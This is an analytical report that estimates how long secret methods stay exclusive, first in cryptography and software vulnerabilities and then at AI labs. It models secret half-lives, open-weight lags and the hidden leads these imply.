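GCHQ thus had the idea to itself for about six years, but kept its discovery secret for almost 28. A historian writing in 1996 from public sources would have dated the invention to 1976 and recorded no secret. GCHQ gained little from its lead, because the computers of the early 1970s were too slow to run the method.

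### Differential cryptanalysis at IBM

IBM's secret was a way of breaking ciphers. Around 1974 an IBM team designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977 for civilian use. It scrambles a message in 16 rounds. Each round mixes part of the key into half of the message and then replaces small groups of bits using eight fixed lookup tables, called S-boxes.

In differential cryptanalysis, the attacker has the target machine encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a known way. The key affects both messages alike, so it doesn't change the difference between them. If it flips a 1 in one message and a 0 in the other, the resulting 0 and 1 still differ. The S-boxes turn some differences into particular other differences more often than chance would. By following the most likely differences from round to round and checking the result against the encrypted text,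 the attacker can work out parts of the key.

IBM's designers knew about differential cryptanalysis "as early as 1974" and built DES to resist it, according to *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) by Coppersmith, a member of the team. One of their rules was that, for any nonzero difference between two inputs to an S-box, at most eight of the 32 possible pairs (one in four) could produce the same output difference. Other rules spread the differences over an average of at least 1.6 S-boxes per round, or about 19 over the 12 rounds that the best attack has to follow. If the boxes behave independently, the chance that a pair follows the whole path is at most one in 4¹⁹, or about one in 275 billion.

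IBM published DES in full but not the reasons for its design. After talks with the NSA, the team concluded that publishing the reasons would reveal the attack DES was designed to resist, and that the United States would lose an advantage over other countries. Because the reasons were secret, many outsiders suspected that the S-boxes hid a deliberate weakness.

Open research reached the attack in stages. Bert den Boer used some of the ideas in 1988 against another cipher, FEAL. Shamir, one of RSA's inventors, demonstrated an attack on a shortened DES in 1989 without explaining it. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, in an attack on a newer version of FEAL. Biham and Shamir's *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, dated 19 July 1990, describes an attack that broke an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer.

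Coppersmith had an interest in defending DES, but the published tables support his account. They satisfy the rules he lists, and outsiders had already worked out several of them by reverse engineering.

### From three months to sixteen years

| Method | Found in secret | Found in public | Lag | First finder became known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key encryption | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months | December 1997 |
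| Prime-number method (RSA) | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 4 months | December 1997 |
| Key exchange | By 1975, written up in August 1976 | November 1976 | 3 months from the report, 1 to 3 years from the idea | December 1997 |
| Differential cryptanalysis | About 1974 | July 1990 | About 16 years | May 1994 |

The key exchange has a range because it is unclear when Williamson thought of it. According to Singh, the three GCHQ men had every basic idea by 1975, and Ellis says only that Williamson wrote it up "much later than he thought of it".

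The number of people searching explains part of the spread. Key delivery was a practical problem for anyone who wanted to protect computer traffic, and small groups at Stanford and MIT were working on it by the mid-1970s. Far fewer people outside governments were trying to break ciphers. Ellis wrote in 1987 of considerable academic activity over the previous decade, so the public field mostly grew after DES appeared. Once it was large enough, three groups of researchers discovered differential cryptanalysis or came close between 1988 and 1990.

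A hint that a solution exists also shortened the search. Diffie and Hellman's paper made public what to look for, and Rivest, Shamir and Adleman had an answer ten months later. GCHQ's staff also knew that a solution was possible, but they took 46 months to get from Ellis's proof to Cocks's method. GCHQ could ask only the few people it had cleared, and none of them found the answer until Cocks, a number theorist, happened to join. The ten-month figure somewhat understates the academics' search, because the Stanford group had already been stuck on the problem in 1975.

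DES gave outsiders a hint of sorts, since anyone could study its S-boxes and see that they were not random. But most people who wondered about them were looking for a hidden weakness, which was the wrong thing to look for.

The last difference is who could talk about the secret. Ellis's family knew where he worked but not what he had discovered. Cocks could tell his wife only because she worked at GCHQ too. Coppersmith names ten developers of DES, and all of them seem to have kept the attack to themselves. They thought disclosure could harm national security, a reason that doesn't apply to ordinary commercial secrets.

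AI research today looks more like cryptography in the late 1980s than in 1970, because many groups work on the same problems from the same literature and researchers move between competitors. Sixteen years would therefore be a poor guess for how long an AI method stays secret. The comparison with cryptography is better for ideas that fit into a few sentences, such as Cocks's, because they are easy to rediscover and to pass on. It is poor for methods whose value can be seen only in a frontier pretraining run, which should stay secret longer because few organisations could rediscover them, whereas a mathematician could test Cocks's idea on paper.

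### How soon rival firms find out

The usual reference on how long companies keep secrets from competitors is a 1985 survey by the economist Edwin Mansfield, who collected data from 100 American firms. On average, rivals learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. Details of what the new product or process was and how it worked generally leaked out within about a year.

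The first figure is how long rivals take to learn that a firm has decided to develop something, which tells them only that the firm thinks it is worth pursuing. If development takes three years, rivals know this for at least half of that time, before there is any product to examine. The second figure is how long they take to learn how the product works, counted from when the firm has developed it.

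Neither figure includes the time the rival then needs to make its own version. A 1981 study by Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner found that imitation cost about two-thirds as much as the original innovation. At that ratio, even a rival that already had the knowledge would spend about $20 million to copy a product that had cost $30 million to develop.

Mansfield's survey is a better comparison than cryptography in one respect, because it measured when competitors learned something rather than when the public did. It also covered firms that hired from one another and watched one another's products. But firms can report only the leaks they know of or suspect, so the survey may have missed rivals that learned something quietly. It also covered American industry in general, where a competitor could often buy a product and take it apart, while a customer of an AI lab usually gets only the model's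 answers. A year is also a longer time in AI, where a method that leaks after a year may already have a better successor.

*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* (Adams, Clemmons and Stephan, 2006) applied Mansfield's question to scientific papers, measuring how long they take to attract citations. The most common lag was about three years when universities cited one another or firms cited universities, and 3.3 years when firms cited other firms' papers. For patents held by the same companies, it was 4.8 years. Adams and colleagues read this as a sign that scientific publishing spreads knowledge faster than the patent system, though they allow other interpretations.

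Their model has two forces. The chance that somebody cites a paper rises at first as news of it spreads, then falls as the paper goes out of date. In the form they fitted, the chance at lag L is proportional to

e^(−β₁L) · (1 − e^(−β₂L))

where β₁ is the rate of ageing and β₂ the rate of spread. When β₂ is very small, as in their data, the peak comes at a lag of about 1/β₁. The average lag is then about twice as long as the peak, and roughly three-quarters of all citations arrive after it. The peak is useful for comparing fields but gives no date by which most interested people know the result.

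Adams, Clemmons and Stephan also compared fields in a 2004 draft that used about 2.4 million university papers from 1981 to 1999. Physics was fastest, with a peak at 1.75 years, and computer science was slowest, with a peak at 4.25 years.

Citation lags are a rough guide to how long people take to build on open knowledge, but they do not measure secrecy. A lag starts when a paper comes out, which is when a secret would end, and runs until somebody else has read the paper, done new work and published it. The figures for computer science are out of date even as a rough guide. ByteDance and Tsinghua University, for example, published their improved version of DeepSeek's reasoning training two months after DeepSeek's paper.

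### Flaws in software that two people find

A zero-day vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker can use and that the maker has not released a fix for. Governments and companies that hold one must decide whether to keep it secret or report it, and the choice depends on how likely others are to find it. As a result, researchers have measured rediscovery more carefully in this field than in others.

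Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, obtained records on more than 200 zero-day exploits (programs that use a flaw) from a private group they call BUSBY. The records cover 2002 to 2016, and more than half the flaws were still unknown to the public at the end of that period. On average, a flaw stayed usable and undisclosed for 6.9 years after its discovery. A quarter lasted no more than 1.5 years, and another quarter more than 9.5 years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.76% of the group's stock.

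Herr, Schneier and Morris found a higher rate in *Taking Stock* (2017), which counted serious flaws that at least two separate parties had reported to the makers of four programs.

| Program | Flaws | Reported more than once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

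The studies differ by more than the 5.76% and 12.7% figures show. In the Chrome data, 6.9% of flaws were reported a second time within a month of the first report. In the RAND data, outsiders had found only 0.87% of the stock of flaws after 90 days, so the Chrome figure is about eight times as high after a third of the time.

The studies followed different flaws. Herr and colleagues studied flaws that people had reported, in many cases for a reward. These people often use the same automatic tools, which feed a program junk data until it crashes, so they tend to find the same flaws. BUSBY's researchers were looking for flaws to exploit. Ablon and Bogart suggest that the two groups look for different flaws with different techniques, and that flaws found by hand often differ from those found automatically. A flaw found twice in a month is also probably easy to find.

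The two studies also measured rediscovery over different periods. Herr and colleagues could count a second report only until the maker issued a fix, since hardly anyone reports a flaw that is already public. One person connected with OpenSSL told them this window could be as short as seven days. Their count is therefore concentrated in the first weeks, when several people may be examining the same new code. Ablon and Bogart followed a stock of flaws for years, and the share that others also found depended on the interval they chose, up to 40% over the full 14 years.

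Counting rules can also change the figures. Herr and colleagues' first version included some duplicates that Google's software had generated automatically or that one person had sent in twice. After they removed duplicates that were not independent, the rate for Firefox fell from 17.1% to 14%. Records can also miss real duplicates. Two teams found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL within days of each other in 2014, after it had sat in the code for years, but OpenSSL's records credit only one of them.

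Both studies miss anyone who finds a flaw and says nothing. RAND counted a flaw as lost only when it became public, and Herr and colleagues counted only reports. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that critics of government secrecy worry most about adversaries who find the same flaws and keep them. The RAND dataset is also small and may not be typical, since it comes from one group. The two results are compatible if easily found flaws are found again within weeks and the ones that skilled people choose to keep last for years.

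AI methods resemble software flaws in that many people look for them in the same places with shared tools, and someone who has one often cannot tell whether anyone else does. RAND also found that some flaws disappeared when a software maker rewrote its code without noticing them, much as a better method can make a training secret obsolete.

Software flaws are a poor model for labs' secrets in other ways. Two people can agree on whether they have found the same flaw, but two labs may reach the same performance with different methods, which leaves it unclear whether either has rediscovered anything. A flaw also loses most of its value once the maker fixes it, while a training method still works after everyone knows it. Finally, anyone can examine the code that contains a flaw without help from the person keeping the flaw secret, but outsiders cannot inspect the systems that labs use to train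 their models.

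## How long the secrets lasted, and what the sample misses

The public record provides some of the five dates for six algorithmic secrets, but not an exact discovery date for any of them.

| Secret and first known holder | Found inside the lab | First outside report | First public product | First independent reproduction | Published recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for splitting compute between model size and data (OpenAI and Anthropic, by hearsay) | Probably between May 2020 and March 2022 | None known | None identified | DeepMind, by March 2022 | March 2022 |
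| GPT-4's large mixture of experts (OpenAI) | Before August 2022 | January 2023 to subscribers, June 2023 to the public | March 2023 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024, at the latest | Basic method in 2017, OpenAI's settings never |
| o1's reasoning training (OpenAI) | By November 2023 | 22 November 2023 | 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek, 20 November 2024 or 20 January 2025 | 20 January 2025 |
| Data-centre designs and software (Google) | Before May 2022 | March 2024 at the latest, in the indictment | None that shows them | None known | None known |
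| Grok 4's post-training (xAI) | Before July 2025 | 13 July 2025, as alleged | July 2025 | None known | None known |
| Claude Code's harness (Anthropic) | By February 2025 | February 2025, with the source of an early version | February 2025 | Unclear | 31 March 2026, by accident |

Three of these secrets have approximate start and end dates. The data rule lasted between a few weeks and 22 months, counting from GPT-3's release in May 2020. OpenAI was the only company with a model like GPT-4 for at most 28 months after pretraining, but the outline of its design became known outside the company after five months, if a newsletter for paying subscribers counts as disclosure. The method behind o1 lasted 12 to 14 months from the first press report. Claude Code's source stopped being secret on an exact date, but it has no useful start date because engineers build a harness over many months. Nobody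 outside the companies can say whether a rival has Google's designs or xAI's methods.

### What sped the losses

A visible product seems to have mattered most for o1, since rival models appeared within weeks of o1-preview but not during the months of rumours about Q*. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one lab has shown that something is possible, others put real resources into doing it too. Its other example is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months of its release. GPT-4 was just as public, but its answers did not reveal how many experts it had.

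The number of rivals searching for a method depends on how many need it. Any lab planning a large pretraining run had a reason to look for the data rule, but only the very few companies that design their own AI chips would look for Google's solutions.

The data rule is a ratio, and the core of DeepSeek's answer to o1 can be stated in one sentence, so both were easy to pass on. Google's designs fill thousands of pages, which makes them hard to give away in conversation. Claude Code's source is also large, but a mistaken upload still exposed it.

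Staff movement plausibly played a part in most of these cases, but no public document shows that a departing employee took one of the six secrets to a rival that then used it. Epoch AI adds that researchers move in both directions between rich and poor labs, so the leaders learn from the followers too.

*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that an open-weight model took more than a year to match GPT-4's ability, while R1 followed o1-preview after four months. The compute a rival needs probably explains much of this difference. A lab with a good base model could match o1 with little compute, whereas matching GPT-4 took a very large pretraining run.

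These comparisons can't show how much each factor contributed. The method behind o1 was visible, short and cheap to try, and many labs wanted it, so any of these could have been decisive. Separating five factors would require far more than six secrets, including pairs that differ in only one factor.

### Half-life and hazard

A half-life would summarise such dates in one number. It is the time after which half of a set of secrets are no longer exclusive to their first holder. The calculation starts from the hazard rate, h, which is the chance per month that a lab loses a secret it still holds. In the simplest model, h never changes. Over a short time dt, the share of secrets still kept, S, falls by h·S·dt, which leads to

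S(t) = e^(−ht)

Setting S to one half gives

half-life = ln 2 / h

where ln 2, the natural logarithm of 2, is about 0.69. With a hazard of 10% a month, the half-life is 6.9 months. Labs would still hold 30% of their secrets after a year and 9% after two. The average secret would last 1/h, or ten months, which is longer than the half-life because a few secrets last very long.

A secret can get out through rediscovery, leaks or theft, and it stays exclusive only if it survives all three. If the three work independently, the chances of surviving them multiply, so the hazards add:

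h = h(rediscovery) + h(leaks) + h(theft)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that rediscovery has a hazard of 6% a month, leaks 4% and theft 1%. The total hazard is 11% a month, which gives a half-life of 6.3 months. Preventing every theft would raise the half-life to 6.9 months, and preventing every leak as well would raise it to 11.6 months. Security could not raise it further, because it does not prevent rediscovery.

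Real hazards change over time and affect one another. If word leaks that a method works, rivals have a reason to look for it, which raises the hazard of rediscovery. A product launch can raise the hazard even more. In another invented case, a lab's secret has a hazard of 2% a month until the lab releases a product in month ten, and 30% a month afterwards. The secret has an 82% chance of surviving to the launch, but within two months of the launch the chance that it is still exclusive drops below half. In a case like this, the release date largely determines how long the secret lasts.

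### The secrets nobody has heard of

Suppose an outsider knows of four secrets, which labs lost after 4, 7, 10 and 15 months (these numbers are also invented). The best estimate of the hazard is the number of losses divided by the total time the labs held the secrets. That is 4 losses in 36 months, or 11.1% a month, which gives a half-life of about 6 months.

Now suppose that labs also hold two other secrets, both 24 months old, that have not got out. Statisticians call these cases censored, because their full lifetimes are still unknown when the data end. They add 48 months of holding time and no losses. The four known secrets are unchanged, but the hazard is now 4 losses in 84 months, or 4.8% a month, and the half-life is about 15 months.

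The probability density for a loss at time t is h·e^(−ht), and the probability that a secret is still safe at time t is e^(−ht). Multiplying the densities for the four lost secrets by the probabilities for the two surviving ones gives h⁴·e^(−84h), which is largest when h is 4/84. A common mistake is to treat the two surviving secrets as if they had been lost on the last day of the data. That gives 6 losses in 84 months and a half-life of 9.7 months, which is still too short.

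An outsider studying AI labs is like someone who knows only about the four losses. Labs don't announce the secrets they have kept, so the outsider doesn't know how many to add, and the estimate of how long secrets last depends heavily on that number.

| Invented secrets still kept at 24 months | Total months held | Estimated half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 6 months |
| 2 | 84 | 15 months |
| 5 | 156 | 27 months |
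| 10 | 276 | 48 months |

Labs certainly have secrets that haven't come out. Shlegeris gives a probable example, character training, which is the part of post-training that shapes a model's personality. Very little is public about how frontier labs do it, and nobody outside them knows how old their methods are.

The sample also understates how long recent secrets last. A list made at the end of 2026 can include a secret that a lab found early that year only if it got out within months. Sorting the known cases by date of discovery will therefore make lifetimes appear to shorten, even if they haven't.

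Other errors make secrets look longer-lived than they were, because a rival can reproduce a method and say nothing. The record also favours famous secrets, which attract the most searchers and journalists. Labs presumably have many small improvements that nobody reports on. These could stay secret for less time than the famous ones because engineers mention them freely, or for longer because nobody looks for them.

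Even a complete list this short would give an imprecise estimate of the half-life. Counting only the four losses, a standard 95% confidence range runs from about 3 to 23 months. Including the two kept secrets changes the range to about 6 months to more than four years.

The real cases don't give a precise half-life either. On the shortest readings, the data rule lasted one month, GPT-4's design five and o1's method 12. Three losses in a combined 18 months of secrecy imply a half-life of about 4 months. On the longest readings, of 22, 28 and 14 months, the half-life is about 15 months. Including Google's data-centre designs raises these estimates to about 14 and 25 months, if the designs were still exclusive when the jury convicted Ding, 44 months after his first upload. The half-life could therefore be anywhere from 4 months to about two years, and this range leaves out secrets that outsiders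 have never heard of. A single ratio and 14,000 pages of documents are also unlikely to be lost at the same rate, so an average of the two would not describe either one well.

### What the outside estimates measure

Several people have estimated how far the leading labs are ahead of everyone else. Their figures measure different things, so they aren't directly comparable, even though most are in months.

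Shlegeris puts the insider's advantage at about 2.5 months. He would be indifferent between taking a job at a frontier lab, with its access to private information, and having a crystal ball that showed him everything he would otherwise learn in the next 2.5 months. Lab employees he asked gave a similar median answer, but he says he isn't very sure of the figure and would like someone to do a proper survey.

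The estimate covers everything useful for making AI safe, including how labs handle misbehaving models and how trustworthy their managers are. Shlegeris considers algorithms and architecture the least important part. The estimate also compares an employee of one lab with a well-connected researcher who hears the gossip, so someone without his contacts would be further behind. The average could be 2.5 months even if a few secrets last a year, as long as most of what insiders know gets out quickly or doesn't matter to him.

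The most common measure is the lag between open-weight and closed models, because anyone can test both. *How far behind are open models* measures this lag on 17 benchmarks, as the time between a closed model first reaching a certain score and an open-weight model reaching the same score. For example, R1 was the first open-weight model to match several of the scores that o1-preview had reached first.

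Two government bodies have made similar comparisons. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers hacking skills. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields. Epoch AI has repeated its own comparison several times, and its *Open-weight models* lists the newest results.

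| Source | Date | What the tests covered | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability (Epoch Capabilities Index) | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | The same index, since January 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | 2026 | Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | 2026 | Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
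| CAISI | May 2026 | Five fields, some tests private | About 8 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Hacking tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking skills | 6 to 7 months |

The sources also disagree on the trend. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since. On hacking skills the gap had narrowed, with UK AISI measuring 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

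A model's measured lag can depend on the test. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on UK AISI's set of 70 short hacking tasks, which puts it four months behind. On a simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found it level with GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier, on a general index of test scores.

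The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI scores Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, at 151.6 on its index, with a range from 148.4 to 159.3. That range includes the central scores of both GPT-5, which was eight months old when Kimi K2.6 came out, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days later.

Lags between models have a similar censoring problem, because a lag can't be measured until an open-weight model reaches the score. *How far behind are open models* dates each gap by when it closed, so that today's figure is comparable with older ones. If it dated gaps by when they opened, recent months would contain only gaps that had closed quickly. But its figure describes the gaps that followers have just closed and leaves out those still open. For instance, when GLM-5.2 reached 51 on yaroslavvb's index, Claude Fable 5 was already at 60.

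*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), measures catch-up in training compute instead of time. For each level of ability, it draws a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them. Across models from 2023 to 2025, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average, halving every two to three months. The threefold yearly gain that RAND cites covers an earlier period and only pretraining. The post's forecast for the following year is a 20-fold drop, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 200-fold.

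R1 is an example of such catch-up. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained it with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, so R1 used about a tenth of the compute four months later. Compute can fall this much because of better public methods, better data, distillation or practice on the tests, as well as a secret getting out. So the catch-up rate can't be used to tell when a rival learned any particular method.

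### Why a lag in capability is not the life of a secret

Followers would lag even if the leaders had no secrets, because they have less compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI. At the growth rates that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report, the leader's effective compute rises about fifteenfold a year, so a tenfold increase takes about ten months (ln 10 / ln 15 of a year). A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would therefore always be about ten months behind, even if it learned every method the day the leader found it. Epoch AI also points out that a company that instantly understood a rival's new model would still need, say, three months to train its own.

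Compute may also explain most of the differences between the leading models. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models released between 2022 and 2025, and separated the effect of training compute from those of the release date and the developer. They found that some developers use compute more efficiently than others, but that compute explains 80 to 90% of the differences in performance at the frontier.

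This is evidence against large exclusive secrets, but weaker evidence against secrets in general. If several leading labs had the same unpublished method, its effect would look like general progress over time. Frontier labs also rarely publish how much compute they use, and Epoch AI marks its estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative.

A simple model shows that a lag reveals little about how methods spread. *Agreements Have a Clock*, a 2026 paper on limiting AI development, describes a follower that advances through its own research and by absorbing knowledge from the leader. In each period, it absorbs δ·(F − F_B), where F is the leader's level, F_B is the follower's, and δ is the speed at which knowledge spreads. The model assumes that the follower starts six months behind.

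If both sides advance at constant speeds, a simpler assumption than the paper's, the lag settles where absorption makes up for the follower's slower research. A follower researching at half the leader's speed will stay six months behind if δ is about 0.083 a month, a rate at which knowledge spreading from the leader would by itself halve the gap every eight months. A follower researching at 80% of the leader's speed will also stay six months behind if δ is only 0.033, which would halve the gap every 21 months. An outsider who sees only the six-month lag can't tell these two cases apart.

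Distillation also makes followers' methods look more advanced than they are, and Shlegeris says in a footnote that open-weight models have probably relied on it a good deal. In the example of the follower with a tenth of the compute, a threefold saving in compute from distillation would cut the lag from ten months to about five without improving the follower's own methods. Epoch AI guesses that the saving is several-fold but says the evidence is patchy.

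The measured lags of roughly three to ten months could therefore mean that labs keep almost nothing secret. They could also mean that labs' methods stay secret for years while their models' answers help everyone else keep up.

The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. V4 Pro performed like models that were two months old on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, but like models that were eight months old on CAISI's tests, which CAISI had committed to before seeing any results. On GPQA Diamond, a well-known set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On an unpublished programming test that CAISI built, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Developers can tune a model to public tests, or fail to remove the test questions from its training text, which would explain why the lag in *How far behind are open models* is almost twice as long on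 private benchmarks.

Distilled models are similarly uneven. Epoch AI compares R1 with smaller models that learned from its answers. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 84% on a standard set of maths problems, compared with R1's 97%. On AIME it scored 29% to R1's 80%, and on GPQA Diamond it scored 34%, where guessing would get 25%. Someone who looked only at the first test would think the small model had nearly caught up.

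Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has divided opinion. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that it had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a lag of six to eight months, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. K3 trailed only the two newest American models on a general index.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by contrast, measured how far models could get in turning software flaws into attacks, using 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76%. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 tasks on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none. UK AISI and CAISI call the results preliminary, partly because the way Moonshot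 hosted the model limited what they could run.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers distillation as a possible reason that K3 does worse on hacking than on general tasks. Anthropic blocks requests for advanced hacking, so a model trained on Claude's answers would see few examples of it. Moonshot denies that distillation produced K3's gains, and it may have put less effort into hacking. If The Decoder's explanation is right, K3's general scores come partly from methods that Moonshot doesn't have, and the hacking test is a better measure of what Moonshot can do with its own.

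## What short-lived secrets imply for a hidden lead

A lab's hidden lead is an advantage in methods or models that outsiders cannot see. The documented cases fit a half-life for algorithmic secrets of 4 months to about two years. A lab can still hold a lead with secrets that short-lived, because it keeps finding new ones while the old ones get out. The size of the lead depends on how fast the lab improves its methods and how long it has each improvement to itself.

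### From half-life to lead

Suppose a lab finds better methods at a steady pace, so that its effective compute triples every year without any new chips. Every gain starts out secret, and each secret has the same chance of getting out every month. Once rivals have a method, it no longer contributes to the lead, so the lead at any moment is the product of the gains that are still secret.

The stock of secrets behaves like the number of people in a shop. If ten people enter every hour and each stays half an hour on average, about five are inside at any time. Tripling in a year means gaining 9.6% a month. With a half-life of six months, the average secret lasts 6/ln 2, or 8.7 months, so the lab typically holds 8.7 months' worth of gains. Its lead is 1.096^8.7, or about 2.2. In general, if methods improve effective compute g times a year and the average secret lasts T years,

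lead = g^T, where T = half-life / ln 2

With a half-life of 12 months, T is 1.44 years and the lead is 3^1.44, or about 4.9. A lab with 10,000 chips would then get as much out of them as an outsider would from 49,000. Doubling the half-life squares the lead, so small errors in the half-life can change the lead considerably. The lead takes time to build. A lab that starts with no secrets and has a 12-month half-life would be 2.2 times ahead after one year and 3.3 times ahead after two.

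Assuming that every gain starts out secret overstates the lead, because labs take many improvements from published papers and several labs often find the same thing at about the same time. If only a quarter of the yearly gain (measured in logarithms) is exclusive to one lab, the exponent is a quarter as large. The lead is then 1.5x with a 12-month half-life and 1.2x with a six-month half-life.

The formula also gives the lab's lead over an outsider who has only the methods that got out. Its lead over another frontier lab is smaller, because that lab has secrets of its own. If a rival finds different gains worth a doubling each year and keeps them secret for as long, then with a 12-month half-life the rival is 2.7 times ahead of the outsider, and the first lab is 1.8 times ahead of the rival.

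### How fast the methods improve

The threefold yearly gain that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite has some support elsewhere. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds about the same rate in the falling price of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post revised in February 2026, lists both figures alongside a 2025 guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times a year. The agreement among the first three figures is weaker than it looks, because the first concerns the compute for training, the second concerns the price of running a finished model, and the third is a guess.

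Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind found a faster rate. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as

C = k · ln F + b

where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three generations of Llama, Meta's open-weight models, because models within a generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. When the team looked only at the models with the best methods for their time, it got about 9.

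The ranges around these figures are wide, from 1 to 50 for the first and from 3 to 40 for the second. Most of the uncertainty comes from k. The first two Llama generations imply fivefold and fourfold gains a year, and the third implies a 20-fold gain, an increase the researchers could not explain.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho's best guess for algorithmic progress is tenfold a year including post-training, with an 80% range from twofold to 50-fold. He adds that his guess might change from day to day.

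| Half-life | 3× a year | 6× a year | 10× a year | 3× a year, a quarter exclusive | 10× a year, a quarter exclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 2.2 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 12 months | 4.9 | 13 | 28 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 24 months | 24 | 180 | 770 | 2.2 | 5.3 |

The largest leads in the table are hard to believe. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly three to ten months, and a lab 770 times ahead in methods alone should have a much longer lead than that, unless it withholds its best models or its rivals rely heavily on distillation.

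MIRI calculates catch-up rates of 16 to 60 times a year, but these do not belong in the formula because they measure how quickly followers catch up, not how quickly a leader finds new methods.

Even the lower rates may overstate how many new secrets labs produce. Ho notes that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain would imply a million-fold improvement, but the two models' designs don't differ nearly that much. He thinks better training data explains much of the gain. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, some of it from outside suppliers such as Surge AI, whose yearly revenue has passed $1 billion. A rival with enough money can buy similar data without learning any secret.

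Scale may explain much of the rest. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without the main improvements of recent years. Most improvements saved less than half the compute, and the saving did not grow with the size of the run. The exception was the transformer, which needed 7.9 times less compute than its predecessor, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one.

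Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the large training runs of 2023 and could account for a total gain of 3,360 times over the LSTM. The transformer contributed 352 times and the Chinchilla rule 3.7 times, together 88% of the total on a log scale. Both were public by 2022. If the researchers are right, much of the measured progress came from applying a few public ideas to ever larger runs, which requires chips but no secrets. But they extrapolate to 10^23 FLOP from experiments that used at most about 10^18.

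The threefold estimate implicitly treated all labs as having equally good methods at any given time, according to Ho, its lead author, who now calls that assumption "clearly false". The estimate therefore assumes that hidden leads do not exist. Parker Whitfill, an economist who has worked with Ho on this question, has argued that the true rate could be up to nine times slower after correcting for this.

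The results on scale also mean that the size of a hidden lead depends on how much compute a lab has. A method might save a small lab half its compute and a large lab four-fifths. The large lab would then gain more from its own secrets than a small rival would from stealing them. A lab will also overestimate its lead if it multiplies together the gains from each of its secrets. In Gundlach and colleagues' tests, multiplying the gains from separate improvements predicted a total gain of 21.7 times, but the combined improvements gave only 7.9 times.

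### When compute share misjudges a lab

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also puts growth in training compute at fivefold a year. At that rate, a hidden lead of 4.9x equals about a year of growth, a lead of 2.2x about six months, and a lead of 1.5x about three months.

On Ho and colleagues' scale, with their value of k, a lead of 4.9 raises capability by roughly 0.27 points, or half the difference they measured between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Matching the full difference would take a lead of about 28.

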